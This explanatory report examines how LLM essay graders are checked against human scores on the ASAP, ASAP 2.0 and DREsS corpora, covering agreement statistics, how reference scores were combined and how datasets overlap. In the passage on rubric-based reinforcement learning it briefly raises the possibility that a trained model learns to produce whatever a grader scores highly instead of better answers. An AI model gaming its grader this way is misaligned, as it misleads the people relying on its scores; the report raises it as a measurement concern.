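# Validating LLM graders against human-scored essays and summaries: ASAP, DREsS and SummHF

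## What it means to check a model's grades against human grades

A large language model (LLM) can score a piece of writing when a user gives it the text, the grading criteria and a scale. This report calls a model used this way an *LLM grader*, though the literature often uses "LLM judge". To test a grader, researchers usually run it on texts that people have already scored and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. The measured agreement depends on many things besides the grader, including where the human scores came from.

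*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes the grading record of one essay by an American sixth-grader. The pupil had read a passage called "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves" and had to write as a man named Luke, persuading others to join the Seagoing Cowboys programme. The pupil takes a side at once ("I think that you should defineatly join"), quotes the passage in support and ends by repeating the recommendation.

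The essay comes with a *rubric*, the written criteria that define each score level, here from 1 to 6. A 4 means adequate mastery with some lapses, and a 3 means mastery that is still developing, with problems such as weak evidence or accumulated errors. The human score is 4. The model used a 20-item checklist that an LLM had earlier written from the rubric, and gave the essay 4 for the claim, 4 for the evidence, 3 for organisation and 3 for language. Those scores average 3.5, halfway between a 3 and a 4. A final adjustment, which the researchers had already fitted to other human-scored essays, converted them into an overall score of 4.

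Agreement between a model's scores and a human's is, on its own, very weak grounds for letting the model grade essays that no person will score. The human scores of the 7,421 essays on which Hong and colleagues tested their method average 2.92, with a standard deviation of 1.01. If those scores are roughly bell-shaped, a grader that gave every essay a 3 without reading it would match the human score about 38% of the time. One that drew scores at random from the same distribution would still match about 27% of the time.

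### The procedure

The check starts with a corpus in which every text already has a *reference score*, the human score in the dataset that the grader's score has to match. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, call it the "human consensus score" and note that datasets produce it in different ways. Some average several ratings, and others have an expert settle disagreements. Some use only one person's judgement, which is not a consensus.

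The researchers next decide whether to adjust the grader's output to the human scale. If so, they set aside a *calibration subset*, a small group of scored texts, and use it to fit the adjustment. Hong and colleagues used 200 texts. The remaining texts, or a fixed portion of them, form the *held-out set*, which is used only to measure agreement. The two sets must stay separate because an adjustment with tunable numbers will fit the texts it was tuned on better than new ones, so agreement on the calibration subset would overstate agreement on new essays. Researchers who fit no adjustment can test on all their texts. Kucia and colleagues did this with all 24,728 essays in their copy of the corpus that contains the Cowboys essay.

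Researchers then have to decide how the grader will score the texts, including how much of the rubric to put in the prompt. Kucia and colleagues tried a short version that gave only the scale and the names of the qualities to score, and a long version that fully described every level. Researchers also have to choose the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output. Kucia and colleagues set it to zero so that the same essay should always get the same score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, set it to 0.7, a common default, and had each of twelve graders score every essay three times. Sunkavalli changed any score that wasn't on the scale to the nearest one that was.

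These choices matter because the check applies only to the model, prompt and settings tested, and the result may not hold for other combinations. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the newer model graded more harshly or more leniently than the older one by more than chance would explain, and the largest shift was 13% of the scale. If an institution validates a grader in spring and the provider upgrades the model in summer, the validation does not cover the new model.

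The researchers then compute an agreement statistic between the two sets of scores on the held-out set. The most common one in essay scoring is *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

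The natural baseline for that number is how well two people agree on the same texts. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) reports this agreement for 14,949 narratives that pupils in grades 6 to 8 wrote for a state assessment in the southeastern United States. Two trained raters scored each narrative on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave identical scores about 91.4% of the time, and their QWK was between 0.94 and 0.96 depending on the grade level. The researchers then drew 500 narratives per grade level for LLM scoring and compared the LLM's scores with the final human scores.

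That is an unusually demanding benchmark, since expert raters on other tests have given identical scores to between 53% and 81% of essays. A grader with a QWK of 0.80 would be plainly worse than a second human rater on these narratives, but would look successful on a corpus where two human raters reach only 0.75 with each other.

DREsS, a collection of essays by university students learning English as a foreign language (EFL), has only one instructor's scores for each classroom essay. Yoo, Han and colleagues (2025) state in *DREsS* that this makes agreement between raters impossible to measure. A grader's QWK on those essays therefore can't be compared with the QWK between human raters.

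Agreement with human grades on the held-out essays is evidence of how well the model will grade new essays only to the extent that the new essays resemble them in topic and in the kind of pupil who wrote them. Hong and colleagues warn that a task with a substantially different distribution of scores may need a fresh calibration.

### What the scores can look like

The Cowboys essay had one human score, and the model gave it four scores before the final adjustment. *Holistic scoring* gives a text one overall score. *Analytic scoring* gives it a separate score for each trait, such as content or grammar. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies of LLM essay grading, of which 37 used analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic ones. Analytic scores are more useful to students because they show what went wrong. They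 also give a grader more ways to fail, since it can get the total about right while misjudging every trait.

A grader's scores can also be wrong in ways that have little to do with how well it tells good essays from bad ones. *Severity bias* is the mean of the grader's score minus the reference score, so a negative value means the grader is harsher than the humans. *Score compression* means the grader's scores are less spread out than the human scores, typically because the grader rarely uses the ends of the scale.

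Suppose five essays have reference scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. One grader gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It has a severity bias of −1 and gets no score exactly right, but it ranks the essays perfectly. A second grader gives them 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. It has no severity bias and matches three scores exactly, but its scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.89 compared with 1.41 for the human scores. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.80 for the first grader and 0.86 for the second.

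The compressed grader has the better agreement statistic, but the harsh grader's fault is easier to correct. Once the harsh grader's bias is known, adding a point to every score gives a perfect result. No adjustment to the compressed grader's scores can separate the essays that deserved a 2 from those that deserved a 3, because it gave both a 3. A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a grader's fault is easy to correct, so careful studies also report the bias and the spread.

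Differences in severity can be large in practice. Sunkavalli's twelve graders scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points on average on the same essays. For a student near a pass mark, the choice of grader could easily matter more than the quality of the essay. Correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. QWK does drop when a grader is harsh, but it also drops when a grader ranks the essays in the wrong order, so a low value could come from either problem.

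### Scoring a text and choosing the better of two

Much of what AI researchers call "LLM as a judge" is a different task, in which the model sees two texts and picks the better one. The human data are also choices, so the model agrees with a person when both pick the same text. Hong and colleagues exclude this task from their study, and success at one task does not imply success at the other.

Severity is the clearest example, because a grader that takes a point off every text will still pick the right winner in every pair, and a pairwise test cannot detect the bias. Winning a pair also doesn't show that a text is good, since both texts might deserve a 2. Earlier experiments cited by Hong and colleagues also found that a model's choice between two texts can change when their order is swapped.

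With enough pairs, choices can be converted into something like scores. In *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings*, Crossley, Kim and colleagues had experts score 400 essays with a holistic rubric and members of the public compare the same essays in pairs. They judged 92% of the non-experts' pairwise ratings sufficiently reliable. But these comparisons only place an essay relative to others in the pool, so someone still has to apply a rubric to decide which essays show "adequate mastery".

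### Why the method comes from essay scoring

Researchers were comparing machine grades with human grades long before language models existed. In 1966 Ellis Page, an American educational researcher, argued that computers could grade essays. His program, Project Essay Grade, used linear regression to predict human raters' scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Page also proposed a standard of success that is still in use. He predicted that the computer would one day correlate better with each human judge than the other human judges did. Testing organisations could readily apply this standard because they commonly had two people score each important essay, so they already knew how often people disagreed. Later commercial systems such as e-rater and IntelliMetric used more features and better statistics, but were judged by the same standard. NAP, Australia's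 national school testing programme, tried a scoring engine called CRASE on its writing test and reported that it was as consistent with human markers as two independent sets of markers were with each other.

Page's program and its successors learned from essays with human scores, so agreement showed how well they had learned the habits of a particular group of raters. An LLM grader can instead start from the rubric alone. If it agrees with the raters without having seen any of their scores, that is better evidence that it can apply the criteria. If the procedure includes a calibration subset of human-scored essays, agreement again partly reflects how well the grader has been fitted to those raters.

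AI researchers have adopted both the method and the data because LLM graders are now widely used outside schools. Developers use them to evaluate other models' answers where no answer key exists, often with rubrics, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes came from educational measurement. They also use them in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In the method Shan and Shao (2026) describe in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an evaluator, which may be an LLM, scores the answer on each criterion in a rubric, and a weighted sum of those scores becomes the reward.

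*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, using a Gemini model as the grader, for roughly $12 in grading costs. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Because these are the grader's own scores, they could have risen because the answers improved or because the model had learned to produce whatever this grader scores highly. A second grader from another company scored fresh answers, and its scores also suggested improvement, though the researchers call that check inconclusive. Evidence that a grader agrees with people would remove some of the doubt, and getting it requires texts with human scores.

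Essay scoring is one of the few tasks with thousands of texts that people have graded against a written rubric, which largely explains why the same datasets keep appearing in studies. Li and colleagues mention an earlier review in which 14 of 29 studies used ASAP, the essay collection from a 2012 competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize. Its successor, ASAP 2.0, is the source of the Cowboys essay. According to Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*, ASAP 2.0 corrects shortcomings of the original by adding consistent rubrics, the source texts and demographic data. SummHF contains summaries and comes from research on training models with human feedback.

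Results from these corpora are not directly comparable. In *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed 46 studies and concluded that the field relies on datasets that are not comparable, partly because they were rated by humans in different ways. The table shows how much even these few corpora differ. The figures for the original ASAP come from *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), and the DREsS row covers only its new classroom essays.

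| Corpus | Kind of text | Who scored it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (original) | 12,978 essays and shorter responses by US pupils in grades 7 to 10, on eight prompts | Two trained raters per text | Varies by prompt, from 0–3 to 0–60 |
| ASAP 2.0 | About 25,000 argumentative essays by US secondary pupils, based on source texts | Human raters with a holistic rubric | 1–6 |
| DREsS | 2,279 argumentative essays by EFL undergraduates in South Korea | One instructor per essay | Three traits, each 1–5 in half points; total 3–15 |
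| SummHF | Summaries | Human evaluators | 1–7 overall |

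## The ASAP essays and how their scores were assigned

Three datasets share the name ASAP. The original comes from a 2012 competition, ASAP++ adds trait scores to the same essays, and ASAP 2.0 is a collection of different essays from a second competition that ended in 2024. The kinds of writing, the scales and the number of raters per score all differ, so a grader's QWK on one dataset is a poor predictor of its QWK on another.

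### The 2012 competition

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored the first competition to see how well software could score writing from American state tests. Testing companies entered nine commercial scoring engines in one part, and the other part was an open contest for software developers on Kaggle, a data science competition website. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, recounts in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024, first published in 2013) that the organisers spent three months asking every state for long essays, and that some of the essays they received were shorter than they wanted.

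The organisers' final dataset had 22,029 texts from six states, written in response to eight prompts. They released about 60% of the texts with their scores and held back the rest as two test sets. Researchers now use "the original ASAP" to mean the 12,978 released texts.

Eighth-graders wrote the essays for prompts 1 and 5, and tenth-graders wrote those for prompts 2, 3, 4 and 6. The counts and score ranges below come from *Rubric-Specific Approach to Automated Essay Scoring with Augmentation Training* (2023), and the rules for combining two ratings come from Perelman.

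| Prompt | Task | Texts | Reference score | How two ratings became one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argue about the effects of computers on people | 1,783 | 2–12 | Sum; a supervisor rereads the essay if the ratings are more than a point apart |
| 2 | Argumentative essay | 1,800 | 1–6 | First rater's score only |
| 3 | Explain how the setting affects a cyclist in a set text | 1,726 | 0–3 | Higher of the two |
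| 4 | Explain why a story ends with a particular paragraph | 1,772 | 0–3 | Higher of the two |
| 5 | Respond to a set text | 1,805 | 0–4 | Higher of the two |
| 6 | Describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building | 1,800 | 0–4 | Higher of the two |
| 7 | Write a story about patience | 1,569 | 0–30 | Sum |
| 8 | Write a narrative | 723 | 0–60 | Sum, with a third rater for 17.7% of texts |

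Accounts of these rules conflict in places. Perelman gives the range for prompt 7 as 0 to 24. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes the reference score on prompts 2 to 6 as either the lower or the higher of the two ratings, while Perelman says prompt 2 uses only the first rater's score. Perelman inferred from the scores that prompts 3 and 4 use the higher rating, a rule the official instructions for those prompts don't mention. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) describes every final score as the sum of the graders' scores, which is wrong for most of the corpus.

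### What taking the higher rating does

Prompts 3 to 6 supply 55% of the texts, so the rule of taking the higher rating affects more than half of the corpus. Suppose an essay's true quality is 3.4, and each rater independently gives it a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. At least one of the two raters will give it a 4 in 64% of cases, so its reference score will usually be 4 even though its true quality is closer to 3.

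The effect is visible in the averages. On the competition's test essays, the reference scores for prompts 3 to 6 were between 0.12 and 0.18 points higher than the average human rating, on scales that span only three or four points. On prompts 1, 7 and 8, where the reference score is a sum, the raters' averages are nearly equal to the reference average.

A program trained on the reference scores can learn to round up in the same way, but an LLM grader given only the rubric has no information about the rounding. Even if such a grader matched the average human rating exactly, it would show a severity bias of about −0.12 to −0.18 on these four prompts. A researcher who corrected for this bias would be fitting the grader to the rule for combining ratings, not to how strictly the raters judged the writing.

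### Shermis and Hamner's comparison

Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, tested the nine commercial engines on 4,343 of the held-back texts. They reported in April 2012 that automated scoring could produce results similar to human scoring. The university went further in its press release, announcing "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

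The table gives their QWK figures, as Perelman reproduces them. The human figure measures agreement between the two raters, and the engine figures measure agreement with the reference score. Shermis and Hamner treated prompt 2 as two tests because its raters gave one score for content and style and another for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The last column is Uto's recalculation of human agreement on the texts now public.

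| Prompt | Two raters, 2012 test texts | Median engine | Best engine | Two raters, public texts (Uto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 2, content and style | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 2, conventions | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | – |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
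| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The values in the two human columns are close, so the public texts are a reasonable substitute for those in the original comparison. At face value, the median engine outperformed the human raters in five of the nine rows.

### Perelman's objections

Perelman mainly objects that the human and engine figures measure different things. Each human rater had to match another rater, while each engine had to match the reference score. He compares this to two people applying for a job as an essay reader. The employer checks the first applicant's scores against one reader's. The second applicant learns in advance that his will be checked against the higher of two readers' scores, so he rounds up whenever he is unsure and gets the job.

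Prompt 2 is the only prompt where the engines and a human rater can be compared on equal terms, because the reference score is the first rater's score and the second rater and the engines were both measured against it. The second rater reached 0.80 and 0.76, and the best engine reached 0.74 and 0.69. This is good evidence that the engines of 2012 were worse than a human at scoring that prompt, though it is only one prompt.

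Comparing engines with the sum of two human ratings on prompts 1, 7 and 8 seems too generous to the engines, although Perelman thought the sums were fair to the human raters. A combination of two ratings contains less random error than a single rating, which makes it easier to predict. Uto estimates that a grader with as much random error as one human rater would reach a QWK of about 0.78 on prompt 1, 0.78 on prompt 7 and 0.70 on prompt 8 when compared with the sum. The median engine got 0.78, 0.77 and 0.68. The typical engine was therefore about as good as one more human rater on these prompts, where engines had appeared to beat people.

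Perelman also objects that much of the corpus isn't essay writing. Average length on prompts 3 to 7 ran from 99 to 173 words, which is about a paragraph. The rubric for prompts 3 and 4 reserves its top score for a response that shows "an understanding of the complexities of the text", and the materials for prompts 5 and 6 call them reading tests. For the airship question, raters had a list of acceptable obstacles, such as flammable gases and violent winds. Perelman, whose only programming class was in 1967, was fairly confident he could write a program to score those answers well by counting key phrases. The organisers had also removed paragraph breaks, so nobody could use the released texts to test whether an engine judges paragraphing.

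This objection still matters for LLM graders, because a researcher who asks a model to rate the quality of the writing on prompt 6 is asking for something the human raters didn't score. Low agreement with the human scores could mean that the model judged the prose accurately but ignored what the essays said about airships.

Perelman's remaining objections are statistical. Nine engines, nine sets of scores and five agreement measures make 405 comparisons, so some engine was bound to look good somewhere by luck, especially with only 304 to 601 texts per prompt. Shermis and Hamner ran no significance tests. Perelman also counts 28 of the 81 engine QWKs below 0.7, a common minimum for operational use, compared with one of the nine human QWKs.

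Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that the criticisms mostly didn't add up, and that he was at least doing research while his critics did little. He conceded that he had run no regression analysis, a condition he said he had accepted in order to test the vendors' software. He added that someone else could analyse the work further. The article includes no reply to the most damaging criticism, which concerned the reference scores.

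*Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a later paper that restates the critique, cites a 2016 analysis by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang as refuting any claim that the engines matched human reliability. Bennett held a research chair at the Educational Testing Service, which had entered one of the nine engines, so the analysis did not come from an opponent of automated scoring.

### Trait scores in ASAP++

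The original corpus is of limited use for testing analytic scoring. *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring* (2023) reports that six of the eight prompts have only overall scores. Prompts 7 and 8 have trait scores, and those for prompt 7 cover ideas, organisation, style and conventions.

ASAP++, released in 2018, supplies trait scores for the other six prompts. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses it to study argument because its traits cover aspects of reasoning, whereas most essay datasets focus on rhetoric and language.

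A single annotator scored each of these essays, using a scale of 1 to 6 per trait for prompt 1, so there is no human baseline for a grader's QWK. The same is true of the DREsS classroom essays. The trait and overall scores for each essay also come from different people working years apart, so a mismatch between its organisation score and its overall score may be due to the change of rater.

*MADRAG* (2026), a study of analytic scoring by several LLMs that debate each other, uses only prompts 7 and 8 for this reason. Those prompts have 2,292 texts, all narratives. Apart from the conventions score on prompt 2, then, ASAP's double-rated trait scores are all for stories, so they can't be used to test whether a grader can judge the parts of an argument.

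### ASAP 2.0

ASAP 2.0 removes several of these problems. All 24,728 essays are source-based arguments scored on the same 1–6 scale. They average 363 words, with a standard deviation of 149, according to Kucia and colleagues. The essays come from the competition that ended in July 2024, according to The Learning Agency's *Datasets*. The publisher says it sampled across economic and geographic groups to help reduce bias in scoring models.

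The official split puts 17,307 essays in the training set and 7,421 in the test set, and the two sets contain quite different mixes of pupils. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (Ormerod and Kehat, 2025) breaks both sets down by grade and reports how well models performed in each grade. The last column gives the results for the paper's best model, Longformer, a small language model trained on the human scores.

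| Grade | Training essays | Test essays | Longformer's QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,094 | 527 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1,648 | 921 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 4,002 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 9,563 | 5,973 | 0.81 |
| All | 17,307 | 7,421 | 0.80 |

The corpus has essays from grades 6, 8, 9 and 10, although writers usually describe it as covering grades 6 to 10. The test set has no ninth-graders, and tenth-graders wrote 80% of its essays. A grader's overall QWK therefore mostly measures how well it scores 15- and 16-year-olds, and the grade 6 figure is more relevant to a school that wants to grade sixth-graders. All six models that Ormerod and Kehat trained did much worse on grades 6 and 8 than on grade 10.

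Scores cluster in the middle of the scale. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on a method for improving LLM graders' rubrics, reports how many essays received each score, and its counts add up to the size of the official training set.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1,252 | 4,723 | 6,280 | 3,926 | 970 | 156 |
| Share | 7.2% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 22.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |

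These counts give a mean of 2.95 and a standard deviation of 1.04, close to the 2.92 and 1.01 that Hong and colleagues report for the test set. The difference in grades hardly changes the overall distribution.

The shortage of top scores makes it harder to fit a grader to this scale. A random calibration subset of 200 training essays would contain about two essays scored 6, and would have roughly a one in six chance of containing none. A researcher could draw more essays from the top of the scale, but the subset would then no longer match the corpus's score distribution.

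Ormerod and Kehat give the QWK between human raters as 0.745, a figure from Crossley and colleagues, who created the corpus. Ormerod and Kehat's own six models reached between 0.784 and 0.798 after training on about 15,000 scored essays. The best prompted model in Kucia and colleagues' tests reached only about 0.60, partly because it had seen no scored essays.

These results do not show that the trained models grade better than people. If the published score combines two ratings, the models had the same advantage as the engines in 2012. The 0.745 also covers the whole corpus. Without a figure for each grade, we cannot tell whether the models' weak results in grades 6 and 8 are below the human level or whether people also agree less about younger pupils' essays.

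A model can reach a high QWK on this corpus without processing the whole essay. DeBERTa, one of the six models, can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it didn't process the end of the longer essays. It still reached a QWK of 0.790. Ormerod and Kehat argue that a model given a truncated essay can't be scoring the essay's organisation faithfully, however high the QWK.

### The overlap with PERSUADE

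Many of the ASAP 2.0 essays were already public with their scores. *RubricWorld* traces the essays to PERSUADE 2.0, and Ormerod and Kehat call ASAP 2.0 an extension of the PERSUADE corpus. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes PERSUADE 2.0 as a set of over 25,000 argumentative essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12, on 15 prompts. Some respond to source texts, and others are independent, written without them.

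The two corpora contain different sets of essays. They are almost equal in size, but ASAP 2.0 leaves out the independent essays and the two highest grade levels, so much of it probably comes from somewhere else.

The overlap can spoil a test without anyone noticing. PERSUADE includes its own holistic scores. A researcher who trains a grader on PERSUADE essays, or includes them as scored examples in its prompt, and then tests it on ASAP 2.0 may be testing it on essays whose scores it was already given. Keeping to the official ASAP 2.0 split doesn't prevent this, so the researcher has to compare the texts and remove the duplicates.

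### Why "QWK on ASAP" is ambiguous

Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, criticise their field for spending so much recent effort on beating earlier models on one standard dataset, ASAP. These papers often report a single number for ASAP, but that number can vary widely for the same grader depending on how the researchers calculated it.

Whether a grader reaches the human level of agreement can depend on which prompts are chosen. In Uto's figures, the average agreement between human raters is 0.79 on the four short-response prompts and 0.68 on the two narrative ones, so a grader at 0.74 would fall below the human level on the first group and above it on the second. The human average over all eight prompts is 0.754, almost identical to the 0.745 for ASAP 2.0, but it averages eight tasks with different scales, whereas the ASAP 2.0 figure describes a single scale.

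Researchers also have to decide whether to average QWK across prompts or pool the texts. Averaging means calculating a QWK for each prompt and taking the mean, which gives the 723 texts on prompt 8 as much weight as the 1,805 on prompt 5. Pooling means calculating one QWK over all the texts, which can be very misleading on the original ASAP because the prompts' score scales are so different.

Pooling prompts with different score scales can inflate QWK. Suppose three responses to prompt 3 have reference scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three narratives for prompt 8 have scores of 30, 36 and 42. A grader that gives every prompt 3 response a 2 and every prompt 8 narrative a 36 has a QWK of 0 on each prompt, because it gives the same score to every text within a prompt. Pooled over all six texts, its QWK is 0.98. Nearly all the variation in the pooled scores comes from the difference between the two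 scales, which a grader can match from the prompt alone. Converting every score to a common scale first makes the problem much smaller, but doesn't remove it if some prompts still have higher average scores than others.

Where the original ASAP used the higher of two scores, Uto used their average, and reports a mean QWK of 0.752 for a standard trained model. NPCR, an earlier and stronger system, has a published mean of 0.817. Uto warns that the two results aren't strictly comparable, partly because NPCR appears to have used the scores that came with the dataset, so some of the gap may come from the different reference scores.

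ASAP 2.0 has one scale and one score per essay, which settles most of these questions, but studies still differ in which essays they used. Hong and colleagues used only the official test set, and Kucia and colleagues used the whole corpus. *RubricWorld* split the official training set into 14,711 essays for training and 2,596 for testing, so none of its test essays are among those Hong and colleagues used.

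## The DREsS essays, each graded by one instructor

The ASAP corpora contain writing by American school pupils, and most of the scores are for the whole essay. Yoo and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, built DREsS because they wanted graders that could give English learners separate scores for content, organisation and language.

DREsS has 48,979 texts, but fewer than 5% are new essays by students. The dataset has three parts, so a result "on DREsS" can mean different things depending on which parts the researchers used.

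| Part | Texts | Source | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREsS_New | 2,279 | Essays from English courses at the university | The course instructor |
| DREsS_Std | 6,515 | Older datasets | Human scores, merged and rescaled |
| DREsS_CASE | 40,185 | Good essays that a program has damaged | A formula |

### The classroom essays

Undergraduates wrote the argumentative essays in DREsS_New between 2020 and 2023, in response to 22 prompts. Most of the students were Korean, and they had scored between 15 and 21 out of 30 on the TOEFL writing section. Each student wrote one essay in class at the start of the semester and another at the end, with 40 minutes for each. The essays average 313 words.

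Instructors scored three traits from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, which gives nine possible scores for each. Content covers relevance and supporting reasons, organisation covers the structure of the argument, and language covers vocabulary, grammar and spelling. The rubric that Yoo and colleagues published for these traits describes only excellent work, so a grader that receives it has no guidance on how a 2.5 differs from a 3.

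Later studies use fewer essays. Kucia and colleagues found that 300 entries had no text, which left 1,979. Hong and colleagues also report a test set of 1,979, but they needed 200 scored essays for calibration as well. Those 200 must have come from another part of DREsS or from the test set. If they came from the test set, about a tenth of its essays were also used for calibration.

### One instructor per essay

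Eleven instructors scored the essays, each grading their own students. They were specialists in English education or linguistics, and six were not native English speakers. They trained with a scoring guide and agreed on scores for two sample essays, which isn't much practice for three traits with nine levels each.

Each essay has only one score, so Yoo and colleagues could not measure agreement between instructors. They compared the instructors' score distributions instead and found no significant differences. This is weak evidence of consistency, because two instructors can have the same average and still disagree about most individual essays.

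Similar averages could even hide a difference in how strictly the instructors graded. According to *FABRIC* (Han, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an earlier version of the dataset, students with TOEFL writing scores of 15 to 18 took an intermediate course and those with 19 to 21 took an advanced one. If an intermediate class and an advanced class got the same average, the advanced instructor was probably stricter. An LLM grader that applied one standard to both classes would then disagree with at least one instructor, however well it judged the writing. Yoo and colleagues don't list the instructor's identity among the data supplied with each essay, so other researchers can't easily correct for this.

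The 2025 paper omits the one measurement of agreement. Yoo and colleagues reported it in a 2024 workshop version, for which five certified English teachers rescored 227 of the essays. Cohen's kappa between the new and original scores was 0.193. Unlike QWK, the basic form of kappa gives a half-point difference the same weight as a four-point one.

A kappa that low is compatible with very different levels of agreement. If two raters gave the same score a third of the time and otherwise differed by half a point, the spread of scores in DREsS would put their kappa at about 0.2 and their QWK at about 0.9. If instead one rater copied the other's score on 19% of the essays and drew the rest at random from the same distribution, kappa and QWK would both be about 0.19. The published kappa therefore can't serve as a human baseline for a grader's QWK.

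### The shortage of low scores

The scores in DREsS_New cluster towards the upper part of the scale. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to instructors' reluctance to discourage students, citing research on Indonesian secondary schools. That is plausible, but another reason may be that the weakest writers were not in these courses, as the TOEFL range suggests.

We can't tell from the scores alone whether instructors graded leniently or few essays were weak, and the answer affects how to interpret a harsh grader. If instructors were lenient, a grader that applied the criteria literally would show a negative severity bias even if it judged every essay correctly. The same bias would be the grader's mistake if there were few weak essays.

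Yoo and colleagues reproduce one essay that got a 1 on all three traits. It is 78 words long, a quarter of the average, and includes the sentence "Their health going bad!"

### What happens when the traits are added

The total score is the sum of the three trait scores, so it ranges from 3 to 15, with 25 possible values. In Hong and colleagues' test set, the mean is 9.94 and the standard deviation is 2.51. The standard deviation in ASAP 2.0 is 1.01, on a much narrower scale. In both datasets, the standard deviation is about a fifth of the distance from the lowest score to the highest.

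Kucia and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.99 for content, 0.93 for organisation and 0.79 for language. The standard deviation of the total score depends on how strongly these traits are correlated. It would be √(0.99² + 0.93² + 0.79²), or about 1.57, if they were uncorrelated, and 0.99 + 0.93 + 0.79, or 2.71, if they were perfectly correlated. The actual value is 2.51, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between traits. This is a rough estimate, because the trait figures also cover DREsS_Std.

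Essays with high content scores usually have high language scores too. Students who argue well may also write better English, or an instructor's general impression of an essay may affect all three scores. Either way, the three trait scores contain less information than three independent scores would, and their total is close to a single overall grade.

Adding the trait scores together can also hide a grader's errors. The best model in Kucia and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B with a short prompt, scored content 0.18 points too high, organisation 0.24 too low and language 0.50 too low. Its total would be 0.56 points too low, which would not show that it overrated content.

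### The essays taken from older datasets

DREsS_Std contains 2,292 texts from prompts 7 and 8 of the original ASAP, 3,584 from prompts 1 and 2 of ASAP++, and 639 from ICNALE Edited Essays, a collection of essays by learners of English in ten Asian countries. American school pupils therefore wrote about 90% of DREsS_Std, although DREsS is an EFL dataset.

Yoo and colleagues fitted the old scores to the three DREsS traits by combining some of them, using weights they chose in consultation with specialists in teaching English. For the stories about patience on ASAP prompt 7, the language score is 0.66 times the style score plus 0.33 times the conventions score. A story with a 2 for style and a 1 for conventions gets 1.65 out of 3 for language. If the rescaling is linear, this becomes 3.2 on the 1–5 scale, a language score that no rater gave directly.

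The selection is also inconsistent. Yoo and colleagues left out ASAP++ prompts 3 to 6 because responses to a source text differ from argumentative essays, but they kept prompts 7 and 8, which are narratives. These narratives make up 35% of DREsS_Std.

A test that includes DREsS_Std is not independent of a test on the original ASAP, so a researcher who reports good agreement on both is partly counting the same essays twice. Training on one and testing on the other carries the same risk as with PERSUADE and ASAP 2.0. The overlap also affects whether DREsS results apply to learners of English. Kucia and colleagues averaged over 6,508 essays from DREsS_Std and 1,979 from DREsS_New, so roughly 69% of the essays behind their DREsS averages come from ASAP.

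### The essays damaged on purpose

Yoo and colleagues made the synthetic essays to supply the low scores that instructors rarely gave. Their method, CASE (short for corruption-based augmentation strategy for essays), starts with an essay that scored 4.5 or 5 on a trait. It then damages some of the sentences to produce an essay with a chosen lower score:

damaged sentences = total sentences × (5 − target score) ÷ 5, rounded to a whole number

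For a 20-sentence essay, that is 8 sentences with a target of 3 and 16 with a target of 1. The table shows what the program would do to an essay arguing that students should exercise more.

| Trait | Synthetic essays | Type of damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 8,307 | Replace sentences with ones from essays on other prompts | A reason for exercising becomes a remark about school uniforms |
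| Organisation | 31,086 | Swap random pairs of sentences | The conclusion lands in the middle of the first paragraph |
| Language | 792 | Replace sentences with very ungrammatical ones from a grammar-correction dataset | A correct sentence becomes one that needed more than ten corrections |

When the target score is 5, the formula leaves the essay unchanged. Yoo and colleagues made the same number of essays for each score, so about one in nine of the synthetic essays should be an unaltered copy of a real one.

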